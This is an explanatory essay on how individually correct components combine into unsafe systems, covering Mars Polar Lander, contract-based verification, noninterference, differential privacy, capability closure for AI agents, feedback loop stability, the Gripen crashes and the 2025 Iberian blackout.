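# How individually safe components fail together: feedback loops, race conditions and shifted inputs, from engineered systems to AI pipelines

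## What does it mean for safe parts to make an unsafe whole?

An engineered system can cause an accident even when every part works as its designers intended. Such accidents have destroyed spacecraft and aircraft, blacked out power grids and injured hospital patients. The same problem now arises in software that connects AI models to one another and to other programs. Safety engineers study these accidents separately from those that begin when something breaks, because more reliable parts do little to prevent them. The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a standard example.

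### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

The lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, turned its antenna away from Earth for the descent, as planned, and never sent another signal. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a review board, whose *Report on the Loss of Mars Polar Lander / Deep Space 2* (2000) concluded that the descent engines had probably shut down while the lander was still about 40 metres above the ground.

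Each of the three landing legs had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the surface. The flight software read every sensor a hundred times a second and treated two "touchdown" readings in a row as a landing. It then had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds, because the lander could tip over if they kept firing. But the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the jolt also set off the sensors. In tests, these false signals typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to produce two readings in a row, which the software stored as a touchdown.

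About a minute later, at 40 metres, the radar reading allowed the software to act on touchdown data. The software first checked for sensors that were stuck on and found none, because the jolt had passed. It marked the sensors as healthy, acted on the touchdown signal it had stored earlier, and shut down the engines. Without thrust, the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

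Engineers on the project knew about the false signals. To guard against these and against failed sensors, a system-level requirement barred the software from using sensor data until the last 12 metres of the descent, later changed to 40. JPL's board found that this clause was lost when engineers transferred the requirements to the document the programmers worked from. Another clause, which was kept, required the software to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere. This was meant to keep the load on the processor constant, a precaution that came from trouble on earlier missions.

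Engineers had several chances to catch the mistake. A leg test on 16 June 1997 recorded the false signal, but the engineers who reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later did not consider it, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the review. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error hid the sensors' response, and they did not unfold the legs again after correcting the wiring. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 JPL experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible problem, but the contractor's description of the design and testing reassured them. The flaw came to light only after the loss, when a test engineer working on the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go of it, and was surprised that the software shut the engines down anyway.

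The board called this the most probable cause, not a proven one, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The project had decided to spend nothing on equipment that did not directly help the lander to land, which ruled out a descent transmitter. The board judged seven of 33 possible failures plausible, including a landing on too steep a slope and a parachute that settled over the lander. The engine shutdown stood out because ground tests supported it. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of the next lander in a chamber at Martian temperatures, and each time at least one leg gave a signal long enough to stop the engines. The board had "little doubt" about the cause, although its chair reminded Congress that no flight data supported the finding (Casani, 2000, *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*). The tests show that the flaw would very likely have destroyed a healthy lander,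 but not that the lander was still healthy when it descended to 40 metres.

### The terms, and a difficulty with them

A *component* is a part of a system that engineers can specify and test on its own, such as the lander's leg sensor or its touchdown program. An *interface* is the point where one component's output becomes another's input, including everything assumed on each side about the other. The leg sensor sent the program a voltage, on the assumption that two readings in a row meant solid ground. *Composition* means connecting components so that they act on each other or on the same surroundings. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The lander would have been in one from the moment its software stored a touchdown at 1,500 metres. An *interaction failure* occurs when components that each meet their own specification act together to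 produce a hazardous result.

Whether the lander fits that last definition is debatable. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson counts it among the accidents in which software "operates exactly as specified", but the board wrote that the software "was not properly implemented". Both descriptions are fair, depending on which document is taken as the specification. The program met the software requirements as literally written. It read the sensors at the right rate, looked for stuck ones when the gate opened, and stopped the engines after two consecutive readings from a sensor that had passed the check. But it violated the system-level clause, which never reached the programmers. Many interaction failures can be described in both ways, because someone can nearly always point afterwards to a requirement that a component ought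 to have had.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the ability of a component or system to do what its specification requires, under stated conditions and for a stated time. Safety is the absence of harm from the whole. A chemical plant that produces on schedule for years while poisoning the river beside it is reliable and unsafe. A railway signal that keeps sticking at red is unreliable, but the trains that stop at it are not harmed. The two properties can conflict, since a signal designed to turn red whenever there is any doubt about safety will delay more trains.

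Leveson explains the difference with a valve. An engineer can test on a bench how reliably the valve opens on command. Whether the plant is safe when it opens depends on what is in the pipe and what the other valves are doing, which a bench test can't show. In this sense, safety is an *emergent* property of the relations between components and has no meaning for one component alone.

Leveson therefore divides accidents into two types. In a component failure accident, a part stops meeting its specification, as when a pipe bursts or a wire breaks. In a component interaction accident, no part has failed, and the harm comes from how the parts affect each other. The two types need different remedies. Stronger materials, inspections and spare parts help against breakage, but a spare does not prevent an interaction accident, because it behaves the same way as the working part it copies.

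Mars Polar Lander shows that backup sensors can make a system less safe. The designers let any one of the three legs stop the engines, so that a dead sensor in one leg would not matter. This protected against a missed touchdown but gave a false touchdown three chances to occur. In the two chamber tests, three of the six leg deployments produced a signal that would have stopped the engines. If half of all deployments do so, and the legs behave independently, the chance that at least one leg triggers a shutdown is 1 − (1/2)³, or seven in eight, compared with one in two for a lander with a single sensor. Six trials are too few for a serious estimate, but three sensors would make a false shutdown more likely than one would, whatever the exact rate. The fix for the next lander was a line of code that cleared the stored touchdown signal on every cycle.

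### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow gives the best-known pessimistic answer in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow rates systems on two scales. A system is *interactively complex* if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. It is *tightly coupled* if a change in one part rapidly alters the others, with little slack and few substitutes. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

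*Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia article on the theory, summarizes it. People add safeguards because nothing they build is perfect, but in a complex system two or more small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that no designer foresaw and get past the safeguards. Tight coupling then spreads the damage before anyone understands it. At Three Mile Island there were four failures, three of which had happened before, and the operators could have handled any one of them alone. Together they melted more than half of the reactor core. Adding more safeguards does not solve the problem, because they add parts and so create new ways for failures to combine. Such accidents are "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some systems with catastrophic potential, cut them back sharply or redesign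 them completely.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two scales but reject his conclusion. They argue that it follows only because the one engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, the duplication of parts and protective devices. They agree that redundancy adds complexity and can itself cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke loose, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown. But engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or fit interlocks that make a dangerous sequence impossible, and several of these measures make the system simpler. Engineers can also prepare for a disaster without foreseeing every path to it, as they do when they equip a ship with lifeboats.

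The reply is strong on engineering but somewhat unfair to Perrow. *Accidents, Normal* names redesign for simpler interactions and looser coupling as a remedy, and observes that most risky systems have moved in that direction. Air traffic control, for example, became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. Perrow expects such redesign to be massive and to sacrifice a great deal of efficiency, while Dulac and colleagues think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Neither text offers figures that would settle the disagreement. The lander's one-line repair favours Dulac and colleagues' view, though the repair was easy only once somebody knew where to look.

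The two sides also mean different things when they say that no single part is to blame for an accident. Perrow's accidents start from failures, though small ones, while Dulac and colleagues point out that components can do the same damage when all of them are working. But Perrow also counts faulty designs and procedures as failures, so a requirement lost between two documents would qualify. Andrew Hopkins criticizes this looseness, among other things, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, where he argues that the theory's concepts are ill-defined and that it applies only to a very small category of accidents. Perrow at least partly concedes the second point, since *Accidents, Normal* describes component failure accidents as vastly more frequent than the kind his theory explains. An engineer who looked only at interactions would therefore miss most of what goes wrong in the industries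 Perrow studied.

### AI models as components

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the systems view to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*; AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model tells two classes apart. They object that developers treat a model's results on tests of bias, robustness or harmful output as evidence that a product is safe, although the model is only one component of the product. They also count as components add-on filters and "guard" models, which screen another model's inputs or outputs.

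Their conclusion goes further, calling claims about safe component performance "merely technical artifice" when they are made without a context of use. Earlier in the paper, they say only that component checks are necessary but not sufficient. The earlier claim is right, because nobody would need to run component tests if they carried no information about safety. The leg test of June 1997 measured how long the false signal lasted. That figure alone did not show whether the signal was dangerous, but combined with the fact that the software took a reading every 10 milliseconds, it was enough to predict the crash. A safety argument therefore needs both component measurements and facts about the context. Some component properties also improve safety in many contexts, which is why Dulac and colleagues recommend replacing dangerous materials with harmless ones.

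One of the paper's own examples supports the same reading. A health-care model ranked patients for extra care using their past medical costs as a measure of illness. Black patients in the United States incur lower costs than white patients for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. A perfectly accurate cost forecast would have been just as harmful in that role, but suitable for planning a hospital's budget. The accuracy score is informative in both cases, as long as someone states what the forecast is for. Engineers can state this in a *contract*, which pairs assumptions about a component's surroundings with guarantees about the component when those assumptions hold.

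Kroll and colleagues argue by analogy from past disasters, not from measurements of AI systems, and the disasters are not always easy to classify. They present Chernobyl as an accident in which investigators found no specific component failure, but Perrow does not count it as a system accident because, in his view, designers, managers and workers all made large, avoidable mistakes. Kroll and colleagues also leave open whether Leveson's methods need to change for systems that developers specify through examples instead of written rules. Those methods include System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which searches for hazards in the control relations between parts. Specifying a system through examples makes an interaction failure harder to define, because saying that an AI model "met its specification" usually means only that it passed the tests its developers chose.

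A *language model* is an AI model that takes in and produces text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. A *tool* is a program, such as a search engine, database or file editor, that the model can call by writing a request in an agreed format. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a request, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, sometimes for hundreds of steps. An *AI pipeline* is a system in which several models, agents or tools pass results to one another. For example, a shop might use one model to sort customers' letters, a second to summarise each complaint, and an agent to look up the order and pay a refund. Even if the shop tests all three separately, the agent will still act on a summary that leaves out something important.

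Three mechanisms cause many of the failures between such parts. In a *feedback loop*, a component's output passes through other components and affects its own later input, so a small disturbance can grow with each cycle. In a *race condition*, the result depends on the order or timing of events that nobody controls, as when two agents edit the same file at once. Under *distributional shift*, a component receives inputs that differ from those its developers trained or tested it on, even though the component that sent them was working normally. The Mars Polar Lander failure was mainly a case of distributional shift, since nobody had tested the touchdown program on a transient signal. It also had a small element of a race condition, because when a false signal lasted between 10 and 20 milliseconds, whether the lander survived depended on exactly when the software took its readings.

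## Why does verifying the parts not verify the whole?

The touchdown program on Mars Polar Lander worked correctly only if two sensor readings in a row meant the lander had reached the ground. Almost every component depends on a condition like this, and testing the component does not show whether the rest of the system meets it. Computer scientists have worked out which extra checks make it safe to reason from the parts to the whole, and for which properties this reasoning fails.

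### Contracts in a chain

Logicians write a contract with assumption A and guarantee G as A ⇒ G ("if A, then G"), which also counts as true whenever A is false. A contract therefore puts no limit on what a component does once its assumption fails. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives the example of a circuit built for inputs of 0 and 1. If a faulty voltage amounts to an input of "1/2", the circuit can behave bizarrely and still meet its specification. The paper also points out that stating an assumption does not enforce it. A keyboard's designers may assume that nobody presses two keys at once, but the keyboard can't stop a user from doing so.

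Suppose one component feeds a second, and engineers have verified that the first guarantees G₁ whenever its assumption A₁ holds (A₁ ⇒ G₁) and that the second guarantees G₂ whenever its assumption A₂ holds (A₂ ⇒ G₂). The chain guarantees G₂ whenever A₁ holds, provided that G₁ ⇒ A₂, because A₁ then gives G₁, G₁ gives A₂, and A₂ gives G₂. Testing either component alone cannot establish that G₁ ⇒ A₂, because G₁ is a guarantee of the first component and A₂ is an assumption of the second. A longer chain needs one such implication at each interface.

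A hospital drip can illustrate how individually verified parts fail together. One program measures the flow from a 500-millilitre bag, and another shows the nurse how many hours the bag will last.

| | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Flow program | The drop sensor works | The output is the true flow, a whole number from 0 to 100 ml per hour |
| Display program | The input is a flow from 1 to 100 ml per hour | The screen shows the remaining volume divided by the flow, at most 500 hours |

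Both contracts are easy to verify. But if the nurse closes the clamp on the tube, the flow program correctly outputs 0, which is outside the display program's range, and the display program divides by zero. It might crash, show an error or leave the previous figure on the screen. The last would be the most dangerous, because the nurse would read "5 hours" beside a drip that has stopped. None of these results violates the display program's contract, because the contract only covers inputs within its range.

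The display program's own tests would probably miss the fault, because a tester working from the contract would try only flows from 1 to 100. A test of the assembled drip would find it if someone thought to close the clamp, but such tests cover only a small share of what can happen, partly because the steps of two programs can interleave in so many orders. Comparing the range the flow program guarantees with the range the display program accepts would reveal the fault in a few seconds. The display program should be changed to accept 0 and show "stopped", because the flow can be 0 and a guarantee that excluded it would be false.

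### Certifying a part before anyone knows where it will go

The car industry formally requires this check. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a *safety element out of context*. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip maker Microchip, defines this as a safety-related element developed without a specific vehicle system in mind. A microcontroller is a typical example, since the same chip may be used in the brakes of one car and the steering of another.

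Normally the carmaker tells the supplier the safety goals, the system's layout and its operating conditions. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier of an element out of context makes justified assumptions about these instead, then derives the safety requirements, design and tests from them. For instance, a chip maker might assume that a separate circuit will cut the power within ten milliseconds if the chip stops responding. The chip's safety case then applies only in cars that have such a circuit. Microchip makes the system integrator, the firm that builds the chip into a larger system, responsible for verifying and fulfilling all these "assumptions of use".

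In contract terms, the supplier proves A ⇒ G and the integrator must show that A is true in the actual car, which can take a lot of work. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* describes network software that HCC Embedded built as separate elements, one per communication protocol, each with its own full development and testing cycle. A customer can pick the modules it needs but must then tailor them to the vehicle system, which produces a new set of tests matched to the new requirements and assumptions.

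*Systematic application of ISO 26262 on a SEooC*, a paper from the carmaker Stellantis and the University of York, criticizes the standard for offering no systematic process for applying the idea. Integrators can also check only the assumptions that suppliers have written down, a limit that a better process would reduce but not remove. If the programmer of the drip display never thought about a closed clamp, the list of assumptions may well omit "the flow is at least 1".

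### When each part relies on the other

Many components exchange data in both directions, so each one's guarantee has to supply the other's assumption. Engineers would like to argue that component 1 behaves well because component 2 does, and vice versa. *A Logical View of Composition* calls this reasoning "obviously (and intriguingly) circular", but it is sometimes valid.

Abadi and Lamport use two similar examples to show that verifying each component sometimes verifies the whole system and sometimes doesn't. In the first, component 1 guarantees that it *never* sends a "1", assuming that it never receives a "2". Component 2 guarantees that it never sends a "2", assuming that it never receives a "1". When the two are connected, neither signal is ever sent. The second example replaces "never" with "eventually", so component 1 guarantees that it eventually sends a "1", assuming that it eventually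 receives a "2", and component 2 does the reverse. The same reasoning would now wrongly conclude that both signals are eventually sent. If each component waits for the other's signal before sending its own, both satisfy their contracts, but neither ever sends anything. A flight-booking program that waits for the hotel to be confirmed would get stuck in this way if it were connected to a hotel-booking program that waits for the flight to be confirmed.

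The "never" argument works because a violation would have to start somewhere. Suppose component 1 is the first to send a forbidden signal. Until then, component 2 had sent nothing forbidden, so component 1's assumption still held and its contract ruled the signal out. There can therefore be no first violation, and so no violation at all. The argument fails for "eventually" because each component can always send its signal later, so neither breaks its contract at any given moment.

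In computer science, a *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. This use of "safety" is narrower than the engineering one, and a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. The main theorem in *Composing Specifications* is that circular reasoning is valid, under some technical conditions, when the assumptions are safety properties, even if the guarantees include liveness properties.

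This restriction is less limiting than it seems, because engineers can usually move the troublesome part of an assumption into the guarantee. Component 1's second contract then has no assumption, and its guarantee becomes "if a '2' ever arrives, a '1' eventually follows". Two such conditional statements clearly don't imply that either signal will ever be sent.

Abadi and Lamport later found a flaw in writing contracts as plain implications. If the surroundings break the assumption A at any time, A is false for the whole run, so the component satisfies the contract even if it had already broken its guarantee before then. *Conjoining Specifications* instead requires the guarantee to remain true for at least one step longer than the assumption. The argument about a first violation depends on this condition, which also allowed Abadi and Lamport to simplify and strengthen their theorem.

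### A leak that only the combination has

An investigator can tell from the record of a single run whether a component has broken a contract of this kind. Confidentiality cannot be checked this way. If the record shows that a public user saw the number 7, the investigator can tell whether that number depended on a secret only by knowing what the user would have seen if the secret had been different.

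*Noninterference*, a property defined by the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, requires that the actions of users who handle secrets make no difference to what other users see. A lecture at UC Davis (2026) illustrates it with Heidi, who has access to secrets, and Lucy, who does not. Their system stores one secret bit and one public bit. Noninterference fails if Heidi's commands change both bits, because Lucy can detect them. It holds if Heidi's commands change only the secret bit, because deleting all of them from the record would leave Lucy's view unchanged.

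This deletion test works only for systems that always respond to the same inputs in the same way. Daryl McCullough extended the property to systems whose behaviour can vary. Roughly, whatever Lucy sees must be compatible with any commands that Heidi might have given. In papers of the late 1980s, including *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), McCullough also considered whether combining systems preserves the extended property. Two systems can each have it while their combination lacks it. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) works through the counterexample.

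Each of the two systems answers secret requests from Heidi. Lucy can stop this work by sending a "cancel" message. If no secret request is waiting for an answer, the system may reply that there was nothing to cancel, or it may not reply. Each system is secure on its own. Lucy learns nothing when she gets no reply, because the system sometimes doesn't reply even when no request is waiting. A reply reveals only that no request is waiting, and Heidi may have made any number of requests that the system has already answered.

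The systems can be connected so that each one's secret answers arrive at the other as secret requests, and Lucy's "cancel" reaches both. Once Heidi makes a request, it circulates forever, because every answer creates a new request on the other side. One of the two systems then always has something to cancel, so if Lucy receives "nothing to cancel" from both, she knows that Heidi has made no request.

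McLean also measures the leak. Suppose a system with nothing to cancel reports that fact half the time, and each system alone works so fast that no request is still waiting when "cancel" arrives. Each system alone then leaks zero bits. In the combination, Lucy receives both messages a quarter of the time if Heidi has been idle, and never if Heidi has been active. McLean puts this channel's capacity at about 0.17 bits per use (the stated probabilities give 0.16), so a spy on Heidi's side could pass Lucy about one yes-or-no answer every six uses.

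The loop causes the failure. McLean proves that a chain of two systems with McCullough's property keeps the property, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback. Secrecy requires that a system can behave in many ways, so that each thing Lucy sees has several possible explanations. A loop removes some of these behaviours, leaving only those in which the two systems' messages match at every step. Removing behaviours can never break a safety property, but it can break secrecy. For example, a system that shows Lucy random digits leaks nothing, but it leaks everything if it is restricted to showing Heidi's digits. Abadi and Lamport's theorem therefore does not apply to noninterference.

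Other definitions of secrecy do hold when systems are combined. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) defines a property that, in its model, stops all flow of information from secret to public users, and proves that combining any two systems with this property produces a system that also has it. But the properties that software tools enforce in practice may be lost when systems are combined. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld) studies a condition enforced by several such tools, including Jif and JSFlow, that allows secrets to affect whether a public computation makes progress. It shows that two programs that satisfy this condition can leak secrets when they run side by side and each regularly gets its turn. A stricter condition, which also forbids leaks through progress, still holds when programs that satisfy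 it are combined. Engineers who intend to connect secure parts therefore have a reason to enforce the stricter condition, even if the weaker one would be adequate for each part alone.

### Privacy losses that add up

*Differential privacy* shows what a property looks like when composition is built into it. It applies to statistics released from a database of personal records, usually with some random noise added. A procedure M has privacy loss ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

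P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With a small ε, nobody can learn much about one person from the result, because the result would have been almost as likely without that person's record.

Suppose a hospital releases two statistics with privacy losses ε₁ and ε₂, adding separate random noise to each. The probability of a particular pair of results is the product of two probabilities, so one person's record can change it by a factor of at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂, which equals e^(ε₁+ε₂). The total loss is therefore at most the sum of the individual losses. Ten statistics with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 1, so one record can change the probability of the whole set of answers by a factor of at most about 2.7, compared with 1.1 for a single answer. The hospital can set a limit on the total loss in advance and stop answering when it reaches that limit.

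The combination is thus less private than any of its parts, but the hospital can calculate how much less from the parts alone. The sum remains valid even if an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. In McCullough's example, by contrast, two components that each leaked zero bits leaked 0.16 bits when combined, and this could not be predicted from the two zeros. Differential privacy does better largely because its definition covers every possible database and every possible result, so a later question cannot involve a case that the definition left out.

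The addition rule, however, assumes that the hospital draws fresh noise for each answer. Suppose the hospital publishes the number of diabetics on a ward and the number excluding one particular man, and adds the same random number to both. Each figure is private by itself, but subtracting one from the other cancels the noise and shows whether the man has diabetes. An audit of either release alone would not reveal that the hospital had reused the noise.

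### Spera's theorem about AI agents

Spera (2026) extends the problem to AI agents in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. In this framework, a *capability* is anything a system can do, such as querying a database or booking a flight. Rules specify which capabilities together make another available. The *closure* of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything reachable from it by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

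The central theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, and three capabilities are enough to prove it. Let u₁ be reading customer records, u₂ sending email outside the company, and f, which is forbidden, sending customer records outside the company. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together yield f. Then:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, so an agent that can only read records is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, so an agent that can only send email is safe.
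- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, so the two agents together are not.

The result depends on some rules requiring several prerequisites together. If every rule had a single prerequisite, two agents working jointly could reach only what at least one of them could reach alone.

Spera examined 900 multi-tool task records from two public collections and found at least one joint prerequisite in 42.6% of them (47.4% in the first collection and 36.5% in the second). In the first, an automatic rule identified the dependencies, and Spera had people check a tenth of the sample. Independent tests on two further collections were still pending. Most joint prerequisites are harmless. In Spera's example of a trip to Paris, a program can issue the itinerary only when it has booked both the flight and the hotel. The 42.6% is therefore the share of tasks that contain the kind of rule the theorem needs. Spera does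 not measure the share in which safe agents combine to do something forbidden, which could be far smaller.

Spera concludes from the theorem that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design", but the proof does not support this. Capabilities in the framework are just labels, with no representation of how well they are designed. If the company replaces the email tool with one that can only write to colleagues, it has replaced u₂ with a different capability, and the rule that leads to f no longer applies. The theorem does rule out approving a combination solely because each part is harmless alone.

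Spera acknowledges that logicians and computer scientists already knew that safe sets need not have safe unions, and that security researchers have studied attacks that combine permissions for decades. Spera claims only the application to AI agents as new. Spera also discloses, on the first page, a provisional patent on verifying the safety of modular AI systems by computing such closures, and so has a financial interest in the view that checking components is not enough. That doesn't affect the proof, which a reader can check in a minute, but it is a reason to look closely at the broader claims. At least one of them, a theorem that capabilities bring diminishing returns, is wrong. It states that a new capability adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one, but in the example above, adding u₂ to nothing yields one capability, while adding it to u₁ yields two.

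The older results on contracts are more encouraging than Spera's conclusion. Spera sets contracts aside partly because no component in the example violates its guarantee. No component of the hospital drip violated its guarantee either, yet comparing the contracts was enough to find the fault. The designer of the email tool could state the assumption that its input contains no customer records. Since the record reader doesn't guarantee this, the check G₁ ⇒ A₂ would fail before anyone connected the two. Spera's remedy, computing the closure of the combined set, is also quick, since its running time grows in proportion to the size of the rule set. Both methods work only if someone has written down the relevant assumption or rule.

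In practice, too, add-on skills for AI agents can pass vetting one by one and still form harmful combinations, as *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found. The paper treats Spera's theorem as proof that such combinations can exist, but the theorem doesn't show how often they occur.

Contracts for AI agents are at an early stage. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) introduces contracts for an agent's tool calls, which a program can check while the agent runs, and presents them as a first step towards composing agents. A language model's guarantee usually rests on a test score, so it holds most of the time at best. Engineers can still reason with such guarantees because failure rates, like privacy losses, add up. If the first model in a chain meets its guarantee in 99% of cases, and in at most 1% of cases the second fails on input that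 meets its assumption, both guarantees hold at least 98% of the time. But engineers have to measure the second figure on the first model's actual outputs, because a 99% score on a separate test set does not establish it.

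## How do feedback loops make stable parts unstable together?

Failure rates add up in a chain of components, and in a loop an error can also multiply. Whether the error grows or dies out depends on every component in the loop and on how long each trip around it takes.

### Loop gain

Feedback is *negative* if the returning signal opposes the original change, and *positive* if it reinforces that change. A thermostat uses negative feedback, since it turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Positive feedback occurs when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker. The microphone picks up the amplified sound and sends it back to the amplifier, and the sound grows into a howl, even though the microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker would each pass their own tests.

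*Loop gain* is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance. With positive feedback and a gain of 0.5, a disturbance of 1 returns as 0.5, then 0.25, and the total never exceeds 2. With a gain of 1.1, the disturbance is 2.6 times its original size after ten trips and 117 times after fifty. It stops growing only when some component reaches a limit, such as the amplifier's maximum volume. Turning the volume down enough to reduce the gain from 1.1 to 0.9 stops the howl without repairing any component.

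### The small-gain theorem

The *small-gain theorem*, whose classic version the engineer George Zames published in 1966, gives a condition under which a loop of stable parts is certain to be stable. A component has gain γ if the size of its output is never more than γ times the size of its input. "Size" can mean the largest value the signal has reached so far. If two components with gains γ₁ and γ₂ feed each other, the loop is stable whenever

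γ₁ × γ₂ < 1.

The proof is short. Suppose a disturbance of size u enters the first component from outside, and let e be the size of that component's total input. This input consists of the disturbance plus whatever comes back from the second component, which is at most γ₁γ₂e. Therefore

e ≤ u + γ₁γ₂e, which gives e ≤ u / (1 − γ₁γ₂).

With gains of 2 and 0.4, for example, the product is 0.8 and the disturbance can grow to at most five times its original size. Each gain is a simple contract that assumes a limit on the input and guarantees a limit on the output, so the theorem is another case in which circular reasoning about contracts is valid. The theorem holds for any delay in the loop, because delaying a signal does not make it larger.

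The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop whose gains multiply to more than one may still be stable. Suppose an amplifier multiplies a signal by 4 and the loop subtracts the result from the amplifier's input. If this happens instantly, a disturbance u leaves an input of e = u − 4e, so e = u/5. The loop removes four-fifths of the disturbance even though its gain is 4, and engineers often want a high gain for this reason. But if the amplifier's output comes back one step late, a constant disturbance of 1 produces inputs of 1, −3, 13, −51 and so on. An engineer who uses strong negative feedback therefore loses the theorem's guarantee and has to check the timing separately.

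### How delay turns a correction into a disturbance

A simple corrector shows how much delay a loop can tolerate. It updates an error by the rule

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−d),

where e(t) is the error at step t, k is the fraction of the measured error that the corrector removes at each step, and d is the age of the measurement in steps. Someone adjusting a shower faces the same problem, because the water coming out left the tap a few seconds ago. The table shows what happens with k = 0.8 if an error of 1 appears at step 0, with no error before that.

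| Step | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.76 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.28 | −1.40 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −1.56 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.55 | −1.08 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.00 | −0.38 | 2.15 |

With fresh measurements, the error disappears almost at once. With a delay of one step, the corrector overshoots, but the swings shrink. With a delay of two steps, the swings grow, and the error reaches −3.20 by step 15. This happens because the corrector still removes 80% of the error it measured, but that error no longer exists, so the correction creates a new one.

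With a delay of d steps, the error settles when k is between 0 and 2·sin(π/(4d+2)). The upper limit is 2 without delay, 1 for a delay of one step, 0.62 for two steps and 0.15 for ten. For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the limit. Exactly at the limit, the error swings forever at a constant size, and each full swing takes 4d + 2 steps. A corrector with k = 0.8 would pass a test with a sensor delayed by one step and fail with one delayed by two, even if the slower sensor reported every value accurately.

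### The Gripen crashes

Delay of this kind contributed to two crashes of the Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter aircraft. On 2 February 1989 the first prototype began to pitch up and down as it came in to land at Linköping, then hit the runway and tumbled. On 8 August 1993 a production aircraft went out of control during a display over central Stockholm and crashed on an island in the city. Lars Rådeström was the pilot both times. He survived the first crash and ejected safely from the second aircraft. Nobody on the ground died.

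The Gripen's airframe is deliberately unstable to make it agile, so a computer constantly adjusts the control surfaces to keep it steady. The airframe and computer together normally behave like a stable aircraft. The pilot watches how the aircraft moves and corrects it with the stick, which creates a second loop around the first.

The machinery that turns a control surface has a maximum speed. Suppose it is 60 degrees per second. If the commanded angle swings by 5 degrees either way once a second, it never changes faster than about 31 degrees per second, and the surface keeps up. If the command swings by 30 degrees either way, still once a second, it changes at up to 188 degrees per second. The surface can't keep up, so it turns only 15 degrees either way and reverses a sixth of a second after the command does.

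This delay makes the aircraft respond late, and a pilot who gets no response tends to move the stick further, which makes the control surfaces lag even more. The computer uses the same surfaces to steady the airframe, so the lag weakens its control too. Engineers call the result a *pilot-induced oscillation*, although the pilot and the aircraft cause it together. Tests with gentle stick movements would not reveal the problem, because the surfaces would not reach their speed limit.

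The 1989 crash is the less clear example of an interaction failure, because the prototype's control software was still immature. Saab revised the software afterwards, but large, fast stick movements could still drive the surfaces to their maximum speed. After the second crash, Saab changed how the software handles this limit, so that a surface reverses almost as soon as the command does. This reduced the lag between command and surface without making the surfaces move any faster.

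### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Positive feedback can also make a system fail without any oscillation. This happened on 28 April 2025, when rising voltage blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal and cut power to more than 50 million people. It was the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The panel of 49 experts found a combination of factors and no single root cause.

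*Reactive power* flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid to maintain electric and magnetic fields. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Power lines produce more than they absorb when they carry little current. Spain's conventional power stations had to absorb more when the voltage rose, which is negative feedback. Its wind and solar plants generally absorbed an amount proportional to their own output, whatever the voltage.

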